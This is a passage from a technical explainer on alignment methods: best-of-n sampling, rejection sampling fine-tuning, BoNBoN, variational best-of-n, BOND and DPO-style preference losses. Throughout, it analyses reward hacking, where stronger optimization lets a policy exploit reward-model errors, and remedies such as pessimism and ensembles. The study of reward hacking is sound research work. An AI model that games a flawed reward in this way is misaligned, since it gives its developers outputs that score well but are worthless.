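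With the recommended β, the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism matches the √(C·ε²) limit up to a constant factor. Choosing this β requires estimates of ε and C, but even if β is wrong, a larger n does not worsen the guarantee. A developer can therefore tune β alone and set n as high as the budget allows.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions, where a program can check the answers, using about 20,000 responses per prompt. The table shows the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single response, with n = 8,192. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, and MATH is harder.

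| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n did worse than no selection at all, and the pessimistic rule prevented this. With ARMO-RM, the largest, the pessimistic rule lost some of the gain. The comparison favours the pessimistic rule because it used the best β for each case while n stayed fixed. When Huang and colleagues tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They suspect this is because the rewards were right-or-wrong. With such rewards, a policy that samples only the reference model's correct answers raises the probability of each by the same factor, so C and C∞ are equal and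 best-of-n is already close to optimal. The evidence so far therefore supports pessimism as protection against a badly chosen n, but not as a way to outperform best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Other remedies

The simplest remedy is to find the turning point and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates it from responses that have both a reward model score and a true reward. HedgeTune can tune n, the temperature in soft best-of-n, or the average number of draws in Best-of-Poisson, a new method that picks n at random for each query. For uniformly distributed scores, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-regularized optimum with the same average score. This makes it useful for exploring different strengths of optimization, but it doesn't by itself protect against reward hacking, because that optimum is for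 the wrong reward.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for best-of-n, the average true reward either always moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. Their conditions allow any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general for this to hold. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses below the 90th percentile of scores, 0 from there to the 99.9th, 1 up to the 99.999th and 0 above. The average true reward is then 0.90 at n = 1, 0.05 at n = 50, 0.94 at n = 5,000 and almost 0 at n = 1,000,000, so it turns twice. The average does have a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases. The averages in Gao and colleagues' experiments had one peak, but their sponge question shows that the curve for an individual prompt can be less regular. Checking a wide range of settings is therefore safer than stopping at the first decline.

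Regularized best-of-n instead changes how the program chooses among the draws. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for typical responses and return the one with the highest value of

score(y) + β·(average similarity of y to the n draws)

They measure similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts' meaning. A KL-based penalty seldom improved on ordinary best-of-n in their tests. The KL-based penalty depends on the probability of the exact wording, so it treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as entirely different responses.

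Jinnai and colleagues tested the method with up to 128 responses per prompt and three weak reward models. They treated a stronger reward model's scores as the truth, and the weak models' rankings had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with its rankings. The method beat ordinary best-of-n in most settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the dataset and the reward model, so a developer needs some prompts with trustworthy scores to choose it, though about ten were enough. The method also compares every pair of responses, so 128 responses require 8,128 comparisons.

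A typicality bonus can't easily correct a very large error. If D's average similarity to the other draws were 0.7 and E's were 0.2, β would have to exceed 14 to rank D above E. A difference of about 0.07 in similarity would then outweigh a full point of reward, so a very good answer could lose because it differed from the other draws.

Reward model ensembles score each response with several models and use the average or the lowest score. If one of five models gave E a score of 10 and the others correctly gave it 0, the average would be 2, below D's 3. The developer doesn't need to know which model is wrong, but this only works if the models don't make the same mistake, and models trained on the same comparisons often do. Eisenstein and colleagues report that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

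Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine an ensemble of reward models with a change in the reference model's temperature. A lower temperature makes rare responses rarer. Squaring and rescaling the reference probabilities in the example reduces E's probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 300,000, but it also reduces D's from 10 to 3 per cent. Wang and colleagues combine the reward models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power, so a very low probability from one model can rule out a response. They propose an algorithm for calibrating the powers, and they report better robustness without a loss of alignment performance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n.

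### Is best-of-n safer than reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n's KL divergence grows only with log n and is about 6 nats at n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, because without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Best-of-n might therefore seem safer, because it stays closer to the reference model.

Gao and colleagues' results do not support this argument. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it could also diverge much further before the score started to fall. A policy can change in many ways unrelated to reward, which increases divergence without making over-optimization worse. At the same proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve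 the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A small divergence from the reference model doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose a policy returns a response 10 per cent of the time that the reference model returns once in a million, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its divergence is only 1.06 nats. Best-of-n limits such rare errors because it returns any response with at most n times its reference probability. Best-of-7 has about the same divergence as that policy, but returns the response at most seven times in a million.

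Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no comparable limit. In the four-response example, adding E barely affects best-of-4, which earns 2.07 instead of 2.08. The KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 also earns 2.08 without E, but with E it earns only 0.37, less than the reference model, because it returns E 82 per cent of the time. PPO might not reach this optimum, and it must sample E before it can learn to favour it, but its objective pushes it towards E.

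Best-of-n can make a bad response at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, but this limit gives little protection when n is large or the reward model's errors are common. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Dubois and colleagues found best-of-n got worse above n = 16 when 25 per cent of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Jinnai and colleagues saw a decline above n = 32 with a reward model trained on little data. The computation required is often a more effective safeguard against over-optimization, because reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original model takes 60,000 responses per prompt with best-of-n, while PPO can get there by training for longer. Best-of-n with 4 or 16 draws is a fairly safe way to use a doubtful reward model, mainly because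 it doesn't optimize very hard.

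## Fine-tuning a model on its own best responses

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to every query, so developers often do the extra sampling once, during training. They sample several responses to each prompt, keep the good ones and train the model to produce them. Researchers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. Sampling 16 responses to each of 100,000 prompts takes 1.6 million generations. Best-of-16 adds 15 generations to each query, so it would add that many after about 107,000 queries, which a popular chatbot would receive quickly.

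### The loop

One round has four steps:

1. The current model generates k responses to each prompt in a training set.
2. A verifier or reward model scores them.
3. A selection rule keeps some responses and discards the rest.
4. The developer trains a model on the kept responses by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log π(y|x), averaged over the dataset.

The next round repeats these steps with the new model. Developers use a response's score only to decide whether to include it in the dataset. They then train with the same loss they use for human-written examples, so they need no critic, probability ratios or KL term. People can also inspect the dataset before training.

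Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR in 2022 to teach a model to reason. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the program keeps reasoning that ends in the right answer. When the model fails, the program gives it the right answer as a hint and keeps any reasoning that then reaches that answer. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced RFT, which samples 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and keeps correct solutions that use different calculations. Pooling samples from several models raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on GSM8K to 49.3 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for ordinary supervised training.

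Dong and colleagues designed RAFT, also from 2023, to work with reward models. Google DeepMind's ReST, from the same year, generates a large dataset and trains on it several times, raising the score threshold each time. ReST-EM, a later variant, uses rewards that mark each response as right or wrong.

| Version | Source of scores | Responses kept | Rounds | Training starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
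| STaR | Known answers | Reasoning that reaches the right answer | Many | Original pretrained model |
| RFT | Known answers | Correct solutions with different calculations | One | Original pretrained model |
| RAFT | Reward model | The top-ranked response to each prompt | Many | Current model |
| ReST | Reward model | Responses above a rising threshold | Several | Current model |
| ReST-EM | Known answers or test programs | Up to ten correct solutions per problem | A few | Base model |

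Selecting responses by a score threshold works well with a verifier, because "correct" means the same thing for every prompt. It works less well with a reward model, whose scores are not comparable between prompts. Selecting the top-ranked responses to each prompt avoids this problem, but it always keeps some responses, even if all of them are bad.

Restarting from the base model takes more training in each round, but it stops the side effects of earlier rounds from building up in the weights. In experiments with ReST-EM, restarting gave similar results on the training tasks and better results on other tasks.

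Meta used another method to limit such side effects in its Llama 2 chat models. It used a reward model to pick the best of several responses from the largest model, then trained both that model and the smaller ones on the chosen responses. When Meta trained one version only on samples from the version just before it, some abilities got worse, such as writing rhyming poetry. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds helped.

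### The target distribution

Suppose the kept responses to a prompt follow a distribution p. The policy with the lowest cross-entropy on those responses is p itself, so the selection rule determines what the model should learn. In the four-response example, a rule that keeps rewards of 2 or more removes A and B and leaves C and D in their original two-to-one ratio. Sampling four responses and keeping the one with the highest reward gives the best-of-4 distribution.

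| Rule | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Keep the top two of four | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| Keep the top one of four | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 0.59 |
| Keep rewards of 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.20 |
| Keep the top one of four, twice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 2.81 | 1.68 |

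Anil and colleagues show that the number of responses kept from a batch controls how far the target moves from the reference model. Keeping all of them leaves the target identical to the reference model, and keeping only one moves it furthest away.

The threshold treats C and D the same, although D is better. At the same divergence of 1.20 nats, the KL-regularized optimum would achieve a reward of 2.59 instead of 2.33 by favouring D. A verifier gives every accepted response the same reward, so filtering with a verifier does not lose reward in this way.

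### Expectation-maximization

ReST-EM takes its name from expectation-maximization, a standard method in statistics for fitting a model with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variable is the response that leads to success. Suppose r(y), between 0 and 1, is the probability that response y succeeds. The policy's overall chance of success is Σ_y π(y)·r(y), and for any distribution q over responses,

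log Σ_y π(y)·r(y) ≥ Σ_y q(y)·log( π(y)·r(y) / q(y) )

The expectation step holds π fixed and chooses the q that maximizes the right-hand side. This q(y) is proportional to π(y)·r(y), and it makes the two sides equal. We can sample from it by generating responses from π and keeping each with probability r(y). The maximization step holds q fixed and improves π. Only the term Σ_y q(y)·log π(y) depends on π, so this step is cross-entropy training on the kept responses. If both steps are exact, the chance of success never decreases from one round to the next.

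Dividing the example's rewards by 3 gives success probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After one round, the policy produces B, C and D with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and its mean reward on the original scale is 2.00. The second and third rounds raise the mean to 2.30 and 2.52. After m rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·r(y)^m. This policy is the KL-regularized optimum for a reward of log r with β = 1/m, so stopping after a few rounds has the same effect as a KL penalty.

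With a verifier, r is 0 or 1, and one round would remove every wrong response if training were exact. Further rounds help because training is inexact. Learning from solved problems can also help the model solve others, which adds correct responses to the next dataset.

### The forward-KL view

A KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Minimising cross-entropy on samples from p also minimises

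KL(p‖π) = Σ_y p(y)·log( p(y) / π(y) )

because p does not change during training. Researchers call this the forward KL divergence. The usual reinforcement learning objective minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖p), with the KL-regularized optimum as p.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use this difference to explain why reinforcement learning with a verifier makes models more accurate but less varied. Their target is the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of right answers unchanged. They prove that as β goes to zero, the KL-regularized optimum approaches this target. Filtering and reinforcement learning therefore have nearly the same target distribution, but they penalize different kinds of deviation from it.

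Suppose a verifier accepts C and D, so that the target probabilities are 0.67 for C and 0.33 for D. A policy that always answers C has a reverse divergence of only 0.41 nats, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never produces D. A policy that keeps C and D in the right ratio but gives wrong answers 30 per cent of the time has a forward divergence of 0.36 nats and an infinite reverse divergence. Training on the forward divergence therefore tends to leave some wrong answers in place, while training on the reverse divergence tends to drop some right ones, although a perfectly flexible model with unlimited training could reach the target with either.

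Kruszewski and colleagues tested the two directions on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. A setting α moved the objective from the forward divergence, at α = 0, towards the reverse divergence, at α = 1. The diversity column shows how varied the model's choices of earlier theorems were, measured by entropy.

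| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 (forward) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 (nearly reverse) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

The nearly reverse objective (α = 0.999), whose results were close to those of GRPO, gained ten points more than the forward objective on single attempts but solved 13 fewer of the 200 problems within 256 attempts. The forward objective raised the share solved within 256 attempts from 86.5 to 88.0 per cent, a gain of only three problems, which is weak evidence that training expanded what the model could solve. The nearly reverse objective solved ten fewer problems than the original model, which is clearer evidence that training can reduce what a model can solve.

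These results probably overstate how well ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning works. At α = 0, Kruszewski and colleagues sampled from the policy as it improved and corrected for the change by weighting each response. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a fixed set of responses from the old model, which wastes more samples on wrong answers and can lead the new model to memorise the right ones.

### Known faults

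The model learns nothing from the responses the program discards. If the model samples A, A, B and D and the program keeps D, the update is the same as if the other three had been C. The probability of A falls only because the probability of D rises and the probabilities must sum to one. At a pass rate of 5 per cent, the program discards 95 of every 100 responses.

Easy prompts also dominate the dataset. With 100 samples each, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 contributes 90 responses and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 contributes 5. The first has 18 times the weight, although the model has much less left to learn from it. This is also where the forward-KL description stops being exact. For a single prompt with pass rate Z, the gradient is

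∇KL(p‖π) = −(1/Z)·E_{y∼π_ref}[ v(y)·∇log π(y) ]

where v(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The factor 1/Z gives every prompt equal weight. Pooling all the correct responses omits this factor, so each prompt counts in proportion to its pass rate. A cap like the one in ReST-EM, ten per problem, changes 90 and 5 to 10 and 5. Keeping one response per prompt removes the imbalance among solved prompts, but does nothing for prompts with no correct sample. With four samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has only a 19 per cent chance of contributing anything.

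Diversity tends to shrink over several rounds. With a reward model, the target distribution narrows each round. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) explain in *BOND* that applying best-of-n to a policy that already follows the best-of-n distribution gives best-of-n². If each round keeps the best of four responses, the target is best-of-16 after two rounds and best-of-64 after three, which in the example answers D almost every time.

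With a verifier, the ideal target includes every correct response, but sampling can miss some by chance. If a program keeps four correct responses to a prompt whose target is two-thirds C and one-third D, there is a 20 per cent chance that all four are C. A model that fitted them exactly would never produce D again, so no later round could recover it. Neural networks do not fit their data this exactly, but they still tend to lose rare solutions. Anil and colleagues counter this by keeping only one copy of each distinct result, which in effect gives rare successes a higher reward. They tested the method on generators of molecules, so its benefit for language models is less certain. RFT keeps only solutions with different calculations, which serves the same purpose.

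Fine-tuning also teaches the model to imitate responses that were wrongly labelled as best. A verifier that checks only final answers accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. If a model works out true-or-false questions properly 20 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, it gets 60 per cent right, and two-thirds of the responses kept for fine-tuning are lucky guesses.

Best-of-n needs many samples to optimize very hard against a faulty reward model, and repeated rounds weaken this safeguard. Best-of-4 returns E, the worthless response with a score of 10 in the earlier example, only 0.4 per cent of the time. Five rounds of exact training on the best of four responses would match best-of-1,024, which returns E 64 per cent of the time, but would need only 20 samples per prompt in total. Developers who use several rounds therefore need to check quality with something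 other than the reward model that selects the responses.

### Matching best-of-n more closely

Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners often performs well short of the best-of-n policy, although in theory it reproduces that policy exactly. Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the reference model. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) also found that the method gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence.

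One likely reason is that each winner contains little information about why it won. The divergence between best-of-8 and the reference model is at most 1.2 nats per response. If the tokens of a 100-token answer have an average log-probability of −1 under the reference model, the cross-entropy is about 100 nats. Nearly all of it comes from arbitrary choices of wording, and learning to imitate the winners can reduce it by at most about 1.2 nats. Researchers have proposed three methods that use more of the information in the samples.

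#### BoNBoN: learning from the worst response too

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, trains on the best and the worst of n responses, y_b and y_w. It relies on a property of the best-of-n policy. That policy multiplies the reference probability of a response at percentile u by n·u^(n−1), so it increases the log-probability of the best response relative to the worst by (n−1)·(log u_b − log u_w). The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average increase is therefore

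g_n = (n−1)·( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1) )

This is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18.2 for n = 8. BoNBoN penalizes the squared distance from this value and adds the ordinary loss on winners:

loss = −α·log π(y_b) + (1−α)·[ log( π(y_b)/π(y_w) ) − log( π_ref(y_b)/π_ref(y_w) ) − g_n ]²

Gui and colleagues set the weight α (unrelated to the setting in the Lean experiment) to 0.005 in their tests, which made the two parts of the loss contribute about equally. With only the squared term, training can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the worst one falls further. They found that the lost probability tended to move to very long responses, which the term for winners prevents.

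They present best-of-n as the shared solution to both terms. For the squared term, this holds only on average, because the best-of-n policy's actual increase varies from pair to pair. Minimizing the combined loss may therefore produce a somewhat different policy.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. For a given change in divergence or response length, BoNBoN beat the reference model more often than any other trained policy they tried. Some settings of direct preference optimization and a related method reached similar win rates, but they nearly doubled the average response length. The same reward model labelled the training responses and judged the results, so the experiment tests how well BoNBoN copies best-of-n, not whether people prefer its answers.

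#### Variational best-of-n: the reverse divergence

Amini and colleagues instead minimise KL(π‖π_n), where π_n is the best-of-n policy. They call this variational best-of-n because variational inference, a way to approximate a difficult distribution with a simpler one, uses the same divergence. They also derive a simpler objective that is never larger than the exact one, −KL(π‖π_n):

(n−1)·E[ log F⁻(y) ] − KL(π‖π_ref)

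The expectation is over the policy's responses, and F⁻(y) is the probability that a response sampled from the reference model scores strictly lower than y. This is the standard KL-penalized objective with the logarithm of a percentile as the reward.

The simpler objective favours the best responses slightly more strongly than best-of-n does when responses repeat. At n = 4 in the example, its optimum produces D 45 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for best-of-4, and never produces A. Models trained on the simpler and exact objectives performed similarly in the reported tests.

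To estimate F⁻, Amini and colleagues sample responses to each prompt from the reference model before training, then use PPO to train the policy. The value of n only sets how hard the method optimizes, so a larger n needs no extra samples. They first tested the method on generating positive film reviews, using GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier as the reward. Estimates from 250 samples per prompt were not statistically distinguishable from those based on 600. Even 32 samples, which took ten minutes on one graphics processor, gave competitive results.

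They trained each method at several strengths and looked for the models that no other trained model beat on both reward and divergence. Variational best-of-n accounted for half of these models, whether they measured average reward or win rate. PPO on the standard objective accounted for 33 per cent by average reward and 4 per cent by win rate, direct preference optimization for 10 and 42 per cent, and BoNBoN for 7 and 4 per cent.

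A second test, on summarization, used a larger reward model to judge the results. Variational best-of-n clearly beat standard PPO at low sampling temperatures, where the model mostly chooses its most likely tokens, and did about as well as PPO at high temperatures. In both tests, best-of-n itself still outperformed every trained policy.

#### BOND: both divergences, in small steps

BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, minimises a weighted average of the two divergences. With equal weights, the objective is

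½·KL(π_n‖π) + ½·KL(π‖π_n)

The forward part is ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n winners. The reverse part is a policy gradient that rewards a response for its percentile among samples from the reference model. Sessa and colleagues tested the combination on news summaries with n = 8, estimating each percentile from 16 samples. The combination reduced both divergences, and it raised the percentile of the policy's responses about as much as the reverse part alone did. The forward part alone raised it less, consistent with the weak results of plain fine-tuning elsewhere.

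A large n requires many samples per winner and magnifies errors in the percentiles. BOND avoids this by training the policy toward the best-of-2 distribution of a moving reference policy, the anchor. If each round matched its target exactly, ten rounds would lead to best-of-1,024 while sampling only two anchor responses at a time. In the practical version, J-BOND, the anchor's weights are a running average of the policy's weights. For each prompt, J-BOND draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor, and trains the policy to imitate the better anchor response. For the policy gradient, it gives the policy's own response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.

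The number 16 makes this crude reward equal, on average, to the logarithm of the response's percentile when the response is a median one. A median response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4 = log ½. The approximation is also close at the 10th percentile, where the expected reward is −2.25 and the exact value is −2.30. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to avoid bad responses.

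With Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given divergence from the original model than REINFORCE did with any of four KL penalties. It increased reward steadily without a penalty fixed in advance, but the developer still has to decide when to stop, since the policy keeps moving away from the original model. Google used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1 and several related models. Gemma 1.1 7B did better than Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in many other ways.

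Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a reward based on percentiles is harder to exploit than the original score. This is plausible for a small number of steps, since E gets the same reward for a score of 10 as for any other score that ranks it first. The percentile reward gives much less protection after many steps, because the effective n keeps doubling.

The evidence does not show which of the three methods is best. Gui and colleagues found that BoNBoN far outperformed their baselines, but it did poorly in the tests by Amini and colleagues, particularly at high sampling temperatures. Sessa and colleagues compared BOND with REINFORCE but not with the other two methods. The experiments more consistently suggest that imitating only the winning responses is inefficient, and that it helps to use the rank of the policy's own responses or to contrast good responses with bad ones.

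### Rejection sampling in production pipelines

Despite these faults, developers still use the simple version, often together with reinforcement learning. Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning for the first versions of the Llama 2 chat models, and later applied PPO on top of it.

DeepSeek used this method between two stages of reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It first trained a model to reason with rewards based mostly on checks a program could run. It then sampled several responses to each prompt from this model and kept only correct ones whose reasoning was readable and did not mix languages. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set before the second stage of reinforcement learning.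 It also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, which gave them much of the reasoning ability without any reinforcement learning.

Tencent used a similar sequence for a model that helps robots understand and act in physical surroundings, as *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes. A first stage of reinforcement learning taught the model to reason about tasks such as locating objects, estimating distances and planning movements. The resulting model then generated four responses to each question in a large set that had answers but no reasoning. The developers selected responses in three ways:

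- The final answer had to reach a minimum score, set separately for each type of task, under the reward used in reinforcement learning.
- Another language model judged the reasoning and rejected repetition, shortcuts and steps that did not follow from the image.
- The developers favoured questions on which the accepted responses agreed, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

About 1 million examples remained. The check on reasoning can catch lucky guesses, which a verifier of final answers cannot do. A drawback of preferring agreement is that samples agree most often on easy questions, which already dominate this kind of dataset.

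The developers fine-tuned the pretrained checkpoint, rather than the model that had written the examples, on the new examples together with the remaining questions that had only answers. They reasoned that reinforcement learning had narrowed the first model's range of outputs and that further fine-tuning would have kept it narrow. They judged one round to be enough.

The second stage of reinforcement learning started from this new model. The developers trained one copy on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and another on tasks with mostly right-or-wrong rewards, such as multiple-choice questions, and then merged the weights. The final model averaged 65.6 per cent over 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the next-best model of similar size in the comparison. These scores reflect the whole pipeline, including its data and architecture, so they do not show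 how much rejection sampling contributed.

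## Training the model directly as a preference classifier

The usual RLHF pipeline fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then trains a policy to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), combines these steps by training the policy on the comparisons with a reward model's classification loss. It computes each response's score from the policy's own probabilities.

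### From the optimal policy to a classifier

The derivation starts from the closed-form optimum, in which π* is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β) and divided by Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels:

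P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β·log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β·log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

In the four-response example at β = 1, the optimal policy produces A with probability 0.085 and C with probability 0.314, while the reference model produces them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. The logarithm of the optimal policy's probability divided by the reference model's is −1.55 for A and 0.45 for C. These differ by 2, which is C's reward minus A's, so the optimal policy and the true rewards both imply that C beats A 88 per cent of the time.

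DPO treats the policy as unknown and looks for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. With s(y) = β·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) as the implicit reward of a response, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model as a binary classifier. Its logit is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, which compare each response's probability under the policy and the reference model. To compute the logit, a program runs both responses through both models and adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens. Training generates no text and needs neither a separate reward model nor a critic. The program can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training starts.

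Training on each comparison makes the winning response more likely and the losing response less likely. As in reward model training, each update is weighted by the probability that the classifier gave to the opposite outcome. At the optimum, a win for C over A has a weight of 0.12 and a win for A has a weight of 0.88. Because C wins 88 per cent of the time, the updates cancel on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

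Rafailov et al. also prove that DPO's change of variables can represent every Bradley–Terry reward function with some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. In their tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did as well or better on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover every response, and the model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy π*. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's optimum generally has no closed form when preferences and sampling are arbitrary. The optimum then depends on how often each pair appears in the data, as do the fitted rewards when annotators disagree.

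Pair frequencies also matter if the model is too inflexible. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests a policy with three possible responses and only one adjustable parameter. With 50 comparisons between the second-best response and the worst, and 5 for each other pair, DPO gave the second-best response a probability of 47 per cent and the best only 21 per cent. With 10 comparisons for each pair, the best response got 48 per cent. A large network has far more adjustable parameters, but it also can't adjust the probability of every response separately.

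### Other classification problems

Researchers have changed what the classifier predicts, often to suit data that do not come in pairs.

| Method | One training example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | A preferred and a rejected response | −log σ(s_w − s_l) |
| IPO | A preferred and a rejected response | (s_w − s_l − ½)² |
| KTO | One response labelled good or bad | 1 − σ(s − z) if good, 1 − σ(z − s) if bad |
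| Binary classifier optimization | One response labelled good or bad | −log σ(s − δ) if good, −log σ(δ − s) if bad |
| Listwise DPO | A ranking of K responses | Softmax loss for each successive pick |
| InfoNCA | K responses with scores | Cross-entropy between a softmax of the scores and a softmax of s |

#### Squared loss on pairs

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out that RLHF replaces preferences with scores and then relies on a reward model to judge responses outside its training data. DPO drops the reward model but still converts preferences into scores. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability that the model's response is preferred to one from a fixed policy, minus a KL penalty. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision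 Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO's derivation does not need the Bradley–Terry model.

The difference between DPO and IPO matters most when preferences are one-sided. Under Bradley–Terry, raising a win rate from 88 to 99.9 per cent increases the reward gap from 2 to 6.9. Under IPO, the same change is an improvement of 12 percentage points. Most datasets compare each pair of responses only once, so every win rate they record is 100 per cent. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes how such data can imply an infinite reward gap. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β.

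IPO avoids this by fitting a fixed margin of 0.5. If C beats A in every comparison, the fitted margin is 0.5. If C wins 88 per cent of the time, the target is 0.5 for each win and −0.5 for each loss, so the fitted margin is their average, 0.38. For a policy that is linear in known features, fitting IPO is ordinary linear regression, whereas fitting DPO is logistic regression. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the squared loss with keeping the probability ratio within each pair close to the reference model's. The drawback is that IPO sets the same target for a clear win and a narrow one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that IPO therefore strengthens the signal from hard pairs and weakens the signal from easy ones.

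Developers can also smooth DPO's labels by assuming that a fixed share of them are wrong. If that share is 10 per cent, the best margin for a pair with one recorded choice is log 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses two label-smoothing methods as baselines.

#### Single labelled responses

A chatbot's users may click thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer without seeing another. *KTO* (2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky optimization for such data, named after the creators of prospect theory, which holds that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO pushes the implicit reward of good responses above a reference point z and that of bad responses below it. The value of z is based on an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. As *Aligning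 Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, separate weights let a developer treat good and bad examples asymmetrically.

KTO needs a reference point, z, because the prompt constant no longer cancels. Good answers to a hard prompt and an easy one may have very different implicit rewards, and z only roughly approximates the correct threshold for each prompt.

KTO's loss also flattens for examples that the classifier gets badly wrong. If a good response scores 4 below the reference point, the slope of KTO's loss is 0.02, compared with 0.98 for a logarithmic loss. This limits the effect of mislabelled examples on the model, but may also keep it from learning difficult ones.

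KTO's developers tested it on unbalanced data by discarding up to 90 per cent of the good responses in a dataset and keeping the bad ones. Llama-7B trained with KTO could still match or outperform the same model trained with DPO on the full data. *SLIME* (2026) attributes KTO's tolerance of this imbalance to the adjustable weights. The result is useful for products that collect mostly complaints, although the test labels came from a preference dataset, not from users' clicks.

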